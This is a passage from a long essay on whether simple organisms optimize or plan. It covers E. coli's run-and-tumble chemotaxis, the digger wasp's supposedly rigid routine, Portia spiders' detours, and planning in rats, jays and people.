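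Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognize shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the thermostat could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, until it makes sense to say that its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins, although he accepts that the difference in degree between a thermostat and a person is enormous.

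Dennett doesn't credit a lectern with desires, even though it stays exactly where it would if it wanted to stay there. We already knew it would stay put, so crediting it with desires doesn't help us predict anything. Yudkowsky excluded the coin for a similar reason, which made optimization depend on what the observer knows. Dennett tries to avoid that dependence by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares.

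Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agrees with Dennett, thinks we should not explain a simple thermostat's behaviour by beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) argues that such explanations are justified only when they unify events that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and these episodes are connected because each is a way to get food. But if an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical and then brings them to its mouth, that one rule covers everything it does, and beliefs add nothing to the explanation. The same is true of a simple thermostat. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree, but says that some things don't qualify at all.

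Bennett's condition seems right about the simple thermostat, and it tells biologists to look for varied behaviours that only a shared goal connects. But it can't show whether an organism searches. The planning thermostat heats early before a price rise and stops heating when the window is open, and both behaviours serve the goal of keeping the room comfortable at low cost. A table of 336 stored answers would produce the same behaviours without searching.

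## The bacterium, which climbs a chemical gradient by trial

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that lives in the human gut. It swims towards certain chemicals, including glucose and the amino acid aspartate, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It does this without a nervous system and without working out which way the chemical lies.

### Runs and tumbles

Each cell has about six long, thin flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot. It then runs again in a new, largely random direction.

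Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured bacterial runs and tumbles in 1972 with a microscope that followed one cell at a time in three dimensions. In one of their tracks, reproduced in Lecuit's lecture slides *Chemotaxis 1* (2021), the cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. The longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. Runs typically last about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second, but the timing is random. A run's chance of ending in the next moment does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

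Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015), in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, tracked 2,551 cells of the same strain. The cells' runs averaged 0.64 seconds and their tumbles 0.19 seconds. They swam at 40 micrometres per second, compared with an average of 14 in 1972. The cells in the two studies probably swam at different speeds because they grew and swam in different liquids. The older microscope also couldn't follow the fastest cells. The average turn was 57 degrees, compared with 68 in 1972. Completely random turns would average 90 degrees, so a tumbling cell keeps some of its old heading.

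When a chemical is more concentrated in one direction, runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer. Runs down it last about as long as they would with no gradient. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calls *E. coli* an "optimist" for this reason.

To see why this is enough, suppose a cell can swim only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and is equally likely to head either way after each tumble. Runs down last one second and runs up last 1.5 seconds. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* takes this ratio from earlier studies, although its own cells showed a smaller difference.

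| Run | Direction | Position if every run lasts 1 second (micrometres) | Position if runs up last 1.5 seconds (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | down | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | down | −20 | −10 |
| 4 | up | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | up | 20 | 50 |
| 6 | down | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | up | 20 | 60 |
| 8 | down | 0 | 40 |

The cell makes four runs up and four down, yet it finishes 40 micrometres higher. Including a tenth of a second for each tumble, this takes 10.8 seconds, so the cell drifts upwards at 3.7 micrometres per second. A cell that made three runs up and five down would finish 10 micrometres lower than it started, but these chance differences average out over hundreds of runs.

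Real cells climb more slowly than this because most of their runs slant across the gradient. A more realistic simulation that Berg describes gave a drift of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of the swimming speed. Real cells also turn less after a favourable run, according to *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis*. The smaller turns help them keep a good heading but not find one.

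### A memory of a few seconds

*E. coli* compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. Comparing the concentrations at its front and back would mislead it, because a swimming cell runs into more molecules at the front whichever way it goes. Brown and Berg showed in 1974 that the cell compares over time, by using an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout the liquid. The concentration was the same everywhere but rose over time, and all the runs became longer.

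To measure the memory, Berg's group fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so the motor spun the whole cell, and gave them brief pulses of attractant. For about a second after a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise, the direction that produces runs. For the next three seconds, it was less likely than usual to do so. Berg inferred from this that a cell in effect takes the average concentration over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. If the concentration rises steadily from 100 to 104 units over four seconds, the two averages are 103.5 and 101.5, and because the difference is positive, the run tends to continue.

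Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes tumbles. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY with phosphate reaches the motors and the cell keeps running.

The memory lies in slower changes to the receptors. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups (small clusters of atoms) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again, and another enzyme called CheB removes them. These changes take several seconds, so the number of methyl groups depends on what the concentration was a little earlier. In mutants without CheR and CheB, the motor's first response to a pulse remained but the later dip disappeared.

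The measured length of the memory depends on the method. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues recorded CheA's activity in 442 cells and found a recovery time of about ten seconds (*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, 2021).

### Exact adaptation

If the concentration rises and then stays at its new level, CheA's activity drops and then climbs back to where it was. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed an explanation in 1997. They assumed that CheR adds methyl groups to all receptors alike, while CheB removes them only from active ones. In a simplified form,

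change in methylation per second = R − B × a

where a is the share of receptors that are active, and R and B set the speed of adding and removing methyl groups. Methylation stops changing only when a equals R/B, and the concentration of attractant doesn't appear in that condition.

Suppose R is 0.1 and B is 0.3, so that a third of the receptors are active at rest. If an attractant lowers this share to 0.2, methylation starts to rise at 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04 per second and continues rising until a third of the receptors are active again. A cell with twice as much CheB would have a resting share of a sixth, but it would return to that share just as exactly. Experiments support this, showing that adaptation stays precise even when protein amounts change greatly.

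In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues identified the mechanism as integral feedback, which engineers already used. The correction in integral feedback depends on the running total of past errors. Here the error is the gap between a and R/B, and the methylation level is the running total. The total keeps changing until the error is zero, so the system can't settle slightly off target.

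The cell therefore contains a controller, but it holds the cell's own receptor activity steady, not the concentration around it. Unlike a thermostat, which stops heating when the room reaches a set temperature, *E. coli* has no preferred concentration. Adaptation only readies it to respond to the next rise.

### How well the cell uses what it senses

A cell would need about one bit of information per second to know for certain, before each tumble, whether it was swimming up or down the gradient. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Mattingly and colleagues found that cells in shallow gradients get about a hundredth of that rate. They also calculated the fastest drift up the gradient that a given amount of information allows, and real cells reached about 66 per cent of it. In the steepest gradient tested, the cells drifted at about 1.7 micrometres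 per second.

The cells are much worse at gathering information than at using it. Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria sense chemicals almost as accurately as the random arrival of molecules permits. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found instead that noise inside the cell obscures most of the signal. Cells capture about 1 per cent of the available information in shallow gradients and up to about 10 per cent in steeper ones.

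This costs them less than it seems to, because the maximum drift grows only with the square root of the information. A hundred times as much information would allow at most ten times the speed. Simulated cells that used everything available drifted only a few times faster, according to Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*

A second paper by Endres, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), argues that the strategy itself tolerates noise. Some larger cells, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, estimate the direction of the gradient and move that way, so errors send them off course. In *E. coli*, errors make some runs too short and others too long, and in a shallow gradient these roughly cancel out. The argument relies on a minimal model with simple, independent noise, but it explains how selection could leave such poor sensing in place. It also suggests that good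 performance doesn't necessarily indicate sophisticated machinery.

### Searching in the world and searching in a model

*E. coli* can reasonably be called an optimizer. A simple hill-climbing program makes a small random change and keeps it if the score improves. *E. coli* similarly swims in a random direction and keeps going for longer if it senses the concentration rising. *The role of tumbling frequency and persistence in optimal run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (2017) describes cells as swimming in a random direction and deciding later whether the turn was correct. In the forum discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), one reader suggested that this run-and-tumble movement resembles gradient descent more closely than evolution does.

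Flint's definition, which is based on how a whole system changes over time, also seems to fit. Cells released at many points around a source of attractant tend to gather near it, and a cell swept away by a current will start climbing the gradient again.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search inside the system, so it does not fit *E. coli*. The bacterium tries one direction at a time, and nothing inside it represents the directions it might have taken instead. It keeps a few seconds of history, but it doesn't record which directions worked or predict where a run will lead. Unlike a hill-climbing program, it can't undo a bad run and has to start again from wherever it ended up.

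The disagreement is about where the search happens. A system searches in the world if it carries out options and responds to the results. It searches in a model if it predicts the results of several options and then carries out the one with the best predicted result. The planning thermostat compared eight heating schedules this way before turning on the heat. To search in the world, it would have had to run each schedule on a different evening, pay for all eight and keep the cheapest.

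A cell that searches by moving through the world needs no knowledge of its surroundings. But it suffers the effects of every bad trial, and a fatal one ends the search. It also does badly when the way to food leads through worse conditions first. If a wall stood between a cell and a source of sugar, and the way round it led through water with less sugar, a planner with a map would take the detour. *E. coli* would get round only by luck, because its rule tends to keep it near the wall.

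The cell may, however, contain something like a very small model. In *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021) derived the best possible strategy for a swimmer with noisy senses. One part of the strategy estimates the current direction of the run, and another uses that estimate to control the motor. They found that a standard model of *E. coli*'s chemistry corresponds naturally to this strategy. We could therefore say that the cell estimates whether it is currently heading uphill, but a planner also needs to predict what would happen if it did something else. The cell's rule has a built-in assumption that good conditions will continue for another second or so, but the cell never considers an alternative.

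So *E. coli* is a reflexive system, and an optimizer only in a wider sense that includes searching by moving through the world. Planning a route would help it little, because collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, and it would soon drift off any course it chose.

### The cell and its descendants

Bacteria undergo trial and error both when they swim and through natural selection. Swimming changes a cell's position within seconds but doesn't change its genes. Natural selection works over many generations and is how antibiotic resistance spreads. If a drug kills all but one resistant cell in a million, the survivor has about a million descendants after twenty rounds of division, nearly all of them resistant.

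Selection also produced the swimming rule, since chemotaxis helps cells reproduce where nutrients are unevenly spread. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) mentions a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, which produced biased run-and-tumble movement in a simulated three-bead swimmer. As with bacteria, each swimmer only followed its rule, and the improvement came from selection among swimmers.

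A bacterium's receptors respond to particular chemicals, whether or not these do the cell any good, so what the cell responds to can differ from what selection favours. In a 1969 paper that Lecuit reproduces, Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to digest galactose still swam towards it. Normal cells largely ignored glycerol, although they can live on it.

Lecuit also includes a 1967 experiment in which John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl selected bacteria for staying put. They placed cells at the centre of a plate of soft jelly, waited while most of them swarmed outwards, and moved some of those left at the centre to a fresh plate. After ten transfers, most of the mutants they found had no flagella and couldn't swim. The researchers set these aside and eventually isolated 40 mutants that swam normally but no longer followed chemicals. Although selection had favoured staying at the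 centre, these mutants did nothing to stay there, and overnight they wandered several millimetres away by swimming at random.

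## The digger wasp and how fixed its routine is

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* feeds her young on crickets or similar insects. She digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she briefly goes inside, then comes out, pulls it in and lays an egg. This routine can be rigid, even though it looks like the work of an animal that knows what its young will need. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is underground, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again without it. If the experimenter moves it again, she makes another visit, and in the best-known version of the story this happened forty times.

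The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to a set of computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story for thirty years, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he raised the possibility that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

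### What the retellings left out

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. In the first colony, every wasp Fabre tested kept going back inside, and he gave up on one after forty attempts. In a second colony some distance away, the wasps were fooled a few times and then dragged the cricket straight in. Fabre tried again elsewhere the next day and got the original result. He believed God had created each species along with its instincts, and he treated the second colony as an exception.

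Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life*, a popular 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. According to the same paragraph, the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment, and their wasp eventually dragged its prey straight in. Wooldridge left out both this result and Fabre's name. Without the name, the story was harder to check, and philosophers and cognitive scientists went on quoting his version.

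Keijzer also collected the results of later field studies:

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea*, tested on three days | Repeated the visit up to seven times, then dragged the prey straight in |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before breaking out |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
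| Willi and L. Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" repeats before breaking out |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 of the Peckhams' species | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen places in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, and finally put it exactly where the wasp had left it. The wasps always pulled it in from there. The twelve wasps that never departed from the routine behaved as if they followed a simple rule: pull the prey in if it is where you left it, and otherwise fetch it and start again. But nearly as many wasps broke this rule, so Wooldridge was wrong to say that the wasp "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in".

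### Reasons to go back inside

The extra visit also has a use for some wasps. Teschner noticed that they enter the burrow head first, turn round inside and come out facing the prey, ready to seize it. Without the visit, they would have to turn round at the entrance, which would be a new movement for them. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, includes this turn in its description of the routine but still calls the behaviour "highly rigid".

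Brockmann suggested another reason, which is that prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Parasites may also get into the nest while the mother is away.

Prey also moves without an experimenter's interference. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why it might be missing when the wasp comes out, and on sandy slopes caterpillars often slide away. Teschner watched one wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times as she turned round to grab it. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. Teschner took this as a new strategy, but it might also have been a lucky variation in her grip, and one success isn't enough to tell which.

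### Fixed action patterns

A fixed action pattern is a sequence of movements that an animal performs in response to a particular trigger, always in much the same form, and completes even when it achieves nothing. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the classic case in 1938. When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside its nest, it stretches out its neck, hooks its bill over the egg and rolls it back. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose usually goes on drawing its bill towards the nest with nothing under it.

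Only part of this behaviour is fixed. The goose keeps pulling even when the egg is gone, but it moves its bill from side to side only while the egg is there. These sideways movements respond to feedback, as a thermostat does, and stop the egg rolling off course.

The wasp's loop is a poor example of a fixed action pattern by this standard. When she comes out and the cricket is no longer there, she looks for it and fetches it, whereas a wasp that behaved like the goose would go through the motions of dragging it in anyway. Baerends described her behaviour as a chain in which each step normally sets up the next. When a step fails, she goes back to an earlier one. The wasps that loop respond to the outcome of each step, but not to the fact that the same step has already failed a dozen times.

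A routine with a fixed order can still depend on memory. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* describes how tadpoles on a frog's back set off a standard sequence: the frog travels to a pool, inspects it, leaves the tadpoles there and returns home. But the frog has to remember where the pools are.

### What a wasp remembers

Baerends found something similar in *Ammophila adriaansei*, which looks after several nests at once and brings each larva caterpillars over several days. He and his wife replaced natural burrows with plaster ones so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. After visiting one of these nests, a mother adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found there, and the effect lasted into the next day.

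A recent experiment seems to support this, though less directly than it first appears. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to 277 *Ammophila pubescens* wasps at different stages of nesting. Just before an inspection visit, 22 of 25 wasps rejected the caterpillar, but just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. They concluded that the decision depends on what the mother learns inside the nest.

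However, they did not change what was inside. The results could be the same if completing a visit switched a wasp from inspecting to feeding. All the wasps in the study that were starting to dig a burrow rejected prey, and 30 of 33 accepted it once the burrow was finished, which looks like a similar switch. The plaster nests are better evidence because the mothers' behaviour changed when the contents did.

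Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied digger wasps' memory in the wild in 2025. They found that mothers can remember the locations of up to nine nests and feed their offspring in order of age, according to the University of Cambridge. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to other females' nests, LBC reported. The researchers also swapped some of the caterpillars that mothers had caught. Mothers given a larger caterpillar waited longer before bringing more food to the wasp larva it was meant for, and started off other offspring in the meantime. The mothers made some mistakes, especially when they had more offspring or when a death had altered the feeding order, according to the University of Exeter.

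This takes an impressive memory, but it doesn't require planning. Suppose a wasp remembers when each nest will next need food, and moves that time back when she delivers a large caterpillar. If she always feeds the oldest larva that is due for food, and starts a new nest when none is due, she will roughly follow the schedule that Field and colleagues saw. She never has to predict what would happen if she fed the larvae in a different order. Not all wasps adjust this much. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* mentions a non-social species whose mothers seem to give each offspring a fixed quantity of food, without checking how much is already there.

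### Spiders that choose a route

The best evidence of planning in an animal this small comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. *Portia* has excellent eyesight and often takes long detours to reach its prey. An earlier explanation for such detours was that jumping spiders head for whatever nearby object will bring them closer to the prey. This method needs no foresight, but it would fail if the only route first led away from the prey.

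Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, built routes of that kind. They put each spider on a platform 25 centimetres high, from which it could see a lure, a dead spider hanging above one of two dishes. A bent metal rod led to each dish, and the spider had to climb down and walk across the floor to the foot of one of the rods. After leaving the platform, it could not see the lure again until it was most of the way along the route. In some versions it had to walk directly away from the lure, or past the start of the wrong route.

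Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders in twelve arrangements, using each spider once. The arrangements formed six pairs, and the two in each pair differed only in which dish had the lure. Most of the spiders that chose a route chose the right one, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, very few spiders chose either route when the lure was in one of the dishes. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a simple rule that would explain the choices, such as a preference for clockwise routes or for routes that began towards the lure, and found none.

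*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which one route led to dead spiders and the other to pieces of leaf. The experimenters removed both after the test spider left the tower, so it could not have used sight or smell to find them. The test spiders chose correctly 251 times and incorrectly 15 times (94 per cent correct), although none had seen the apparatus before. The ability is not confined to *Portia*. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention from their last common ancestor* reports a similar test of fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spider, all of which chose the right route significantly more often than the wrong one.

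Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that works out a solution before acting, and not merely a Skinnerian creature, which learns by trying things. The spiders had to remember something about the route and had no chance to learn it by trial and error. Other experiments suggest they also remember the prey. When a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds and then revealed a different species, fewer spiders attacked than when the prey was unchanged.

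But the spiders might have managed without predicting where each route would take them. From the tower, a spider could trace the rod by eye from the prey to the ground, remember where it ended and walk there. This would work in all twelve of Tarsitano and Jackson's arrangements. It would still be a kind of search, and much safer than *E. coli*'s, since a spider loses little by looking at the wrong route. But the spider would be searching the scene in front of it, not a model of what would happen if it set off. Tarsitano and Jackson thought the next step was to study how the spiders scan their surroundings.

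*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues against always preferring the simpler explanation, and says researchers should choose their starting hypothesis based on what they know about an animal's brain and way of life. *Portia* hunts many kinds of spider that behave differently, and jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory compared with most other arachnids. These facts make sophisticated abilities more likely, but they don't show whether those abilities include comparing predicted outcomes. A more decisive test would make the right choice depend on something the spider had learned earlier and could not see from the tower, as some experiments with rats do.

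### Changing course after a failure

*Portia* can also solve problems by trial and error. Cross and colleagues describe experiments in which a spider on a small island in a tray of water could leave by leaping or swimming. The experimenters decided beforehand which method would work, then used a plastic scoop to make waves that helped the spider across if it chose that method and pushed it back if it chose the other. Spiders that succeeded tended to use the same method for the next stretch of water, and those that failed tended to switch.

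Seven spider species that deceive their prey by plucking its web, trying different signals until one works, could solve this problem. Two related species that do not hunt this way showed no sign of solving it. These spiders search by trying options in the world, as *E. coli* does, but unlike the bacterium they remember which option failed.

Desert ants also respond to repeated failure. Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) made ants repeat a familiar stretch of their route home without letting them enter the nest, which is close to what Fabre did to his wasps. Over successive trips, the ants wandered more from side to side and stopped more often to turn and look around. An ant could do this by following a rule to explore more whenever a familiar route fails to lead home. This behaviour is more flexible than the looping wasp's, but it doesn't require the ant to imagine another route.

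### What a disturbance can show

In ordinary conditions, a wasp following a chain of triggers and a wasp picturing a well-fed larva would do the same things, just as the simple and planning thermostats did until the fuel price changed. To tell them apart, an experiment should ideally use a disturbance that the animal's ancestors never met, because the animal may already have evolved a rule for a familiar one. Fabre's experiment meets this condition only in part. Wasps must often have lost a cricket once or twice, but probably never forty times in a row with the cricket put back within reach each time.

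Breaking out of the loop is weak evidence of planning. If the urge to inspect the burrow faded a little each time, a wasp would eventually skip the inspection without understanding anything about the experiment. Differences in how fast the urge faded could also explain why Fabre's colonies differed.

The wasp's repeated visits are also weak evidence against planning. Suppose an extra visit takes a minute, and skipping it creates a 1 in 20 chance that the prey will get stuck and take an hour to free. Skipping the visit then wastes three minutes on average, so a planner would go back inside every time. It would do better only if its model of the world included an experimenter waiting for it to go inside, just as the planning thermostat needed a window sensor to stop wasting heat.

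Even if a wasp's loop is entirely reflexive, we can infer little from it about the rest of the wasp's behaviour. *Ammophila adriaansei* repeated its visit up to twenty times when Baerends moved its caterpillar, but the same species also adjusted its deliveries to what it had found in his plaster nests the day before.

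## Animals that plan, from rats to humans

Researchers can test rats for planning more strictly than wasps or jumping spiders, because they can record from a rat's brain while the animal decides. The best evidence of planning would show that an animal represents more than one option it isn't currently taking, and that its choice depends on what it predicts for each. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence, and is most useful when the right choice depends on combining facts the animal learned separately, so that neither a habit nor an inherited rule would produce it.

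### Rats that pause at a junction

A rat in a maze often stops at a junction and looks back and forth between the paths. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought it was trying out each path in its head, and psychologists call the behaviour vicarious trial and error. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, rats don't do this at first, when they choose at random, but do it often while they are improving and stop once they have mastered the task.

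The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells. Each one fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can work out where the rat is by recording many at once. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat paused at a choice point, the position its place cells represented moved ahead of it, first down one path and then the other. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) describes activity that switched between two upcoming paths at eight cycles per second.

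A stronger test is whether this activity predicts where the rat goes. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put four rats in a two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells. Each rat alternated between finding liquid chocolate in an unknown well and returning to a "home" well for more. The home well changed each day. For the first 19 rounds of a day, the unknown well was always a new one, so each trip home had a new combination of start and finish.

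The researchers recorded up to 250 neurons at a time. While the rats stood still, their place cells often fired in sequences that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. When a rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They also matched the rat's next route better than its previous one, even in the first 19 rounds. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, the home well appeared in the paths less often.

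The main objection is that the sequences may be part of how the brain stores memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* takes this view because in some other tasks the sequences don't match what the animal prefers to do. It accepts that other parts of the brain may sometimes use them to make decisions. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that rats with a damaged hippocampus choose less accurately when the location of a reward keeps changing. But a rat with a poor memory would also choose badly, so this doesn't settle whether the sequences are for planning or for memory. Pfeiffer and Foster also used an open arena, and they didn't know whether the sequences could find the best way round a barrier.

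Three studies in the summer of 2026 looked at theta sweeps, which are similar bursts of activity that occur several times a second and represent places ahead of a moving rat. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze of hexagonal platforms. At each step, the rat waited on one platform until it could choose between two neighbouring ones, and often neither led straight to the goal. The sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal whichever way the rat was moving, and did so more consistently before correct choices.

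This shows that rats represent a goal separately from their own movement, but it is less clear whether they were comparing options. The sweeps before each choice came before the rat knew which two platforms it would get, and their direction didn't predict which way it went next. The sweeps could have worked like a compass, with the rat taking whichever platform lay closer to the direction of the goal.

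In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues found that sweeps also follow a moving target, even when the rat has not learned a goal location. They compare the sweeps to attention. In *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026), Redish, who was not involved in the 2026 studies, said that goal-directed sweeps are thought to be some sort of planning signal. Edvard Moser, one of Vollan's co-authors, called them a short-distance planning mechanism but said that planning in general involves more. Rats clearly represent places they could go, sometimes more than one in turn, but the evidence that they choose by comparing what would happen in each place is still indirect.

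### Jays that store breakfast

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In an experiment that Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007, eight jays learned that they would get breakfast after a night in one room but not after a night in another. During this training they had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they couldn't learn by trial which room was the better place to store food. One evening they unexpectedly received food they could hide. They put an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*.

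*Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second version, in which one room offered peanuts in the morning and the other kibble. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* reports that jays in such experiments tend to store each food where it will be missing.

A jay could pass both tests without imagining the next morning by following a simple rule, which is to hide more of a food wherever it has previously gone without that food. Selection could plausibly have produced such a rule, since storing food is most useful where food runs short. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* recounts a different objection from Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis. They argued that jays hadn't shown they could anticipate a future desire, because the birds did not prefer to store the food they would later want more.

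Later findings are mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that Canada jays failed the test that scrub jays had passed, and that some results on planning in animals have failed to replicate. It also cites experiments in which scrub jays and Eurasian jays seemed to prepare for needs they didn't yet have. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, scrub jays hid food as readily where they would get it back after 49 hours as where they would get it back after one hour. The birds may not have minded waiting, or may not have represented the delay at all.

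The breakfast experiment is still better evidence of planning than the wasp's burrow or the spider's detour. The jays used what they had learned while hungry in the morning to guide a different behavior in the evening, which a habit could not explain.

### How far ahead people think

People can plan, but how far ahead they plan is hard to measure. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game like noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can memorize a good reply to each.

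The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations first and drops the poor ones. It skips some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play it finds. The model predicted 41 per cent of the moves not used to fit it, and the squares in its search resembled the ones players looked at.

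Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app. In a separate experiment, people planned further ahead when they had 20 seconds per move instead of five, but they played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more.

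Gobet and Waters (2023), responding to the study in *Searching for answers*, take up an old dispute about whether experts win by searching further or by recognizing patterns. The two explanations are compatible. Van Opheusden's stronger players were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, and quicker recognition could leave more time for search. The more serious problem is that researchers infer planning depth from the model that best fits a player's moves, rather than observing it directly. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of four to six moves, but a version of the model that stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change gave lower figures.

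A follow-up suggests that people search much less in unfamiliar games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people judged who was likely to win each game before playing it. A model that simulated a handful of games, looking only one move ahead at each turn, explained 81 per cent of the variation in these judgements. A model of an expert, which looked about five moves ahead, explained 65 per cent and evaluated about 500 times as many positions.

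People also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants solved puzzles that required planning one to eight steps ahead. Their first attempts usually most resembled those of a planner that searched exactly as far as the puzzle required.

### Prey that plan and prey that follow habits

These experiments show which animals may plan, but not when planning helps them survive. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used a computer simulation to study when it helps. A prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least 14 moves away, before a predator caught it. The predator started in a random place and moved about 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved roughly at random.

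The planning prey had a map of the grid and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. Before each move, it simulated sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, and favoured the move with the best expected result. Mugan and MacIver varied how many future states it could simulate, from one to 5,000. Even 5,000 states covered only about six moves, because with four directions to choose from, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible six-move sequences.

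The habitual prey chose from a library of complete routes that a planning prey had already taken and survived. It was more likely to pick routes that had worked well before, but once it picked one, it followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

In one set of simulations, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Seeing farther helped the prey survive and made extra planning more valuable. But the successful routes were nearly all alike, running along the edges of the grid, so the habitual prey did about as well as the best planner at every visual range.

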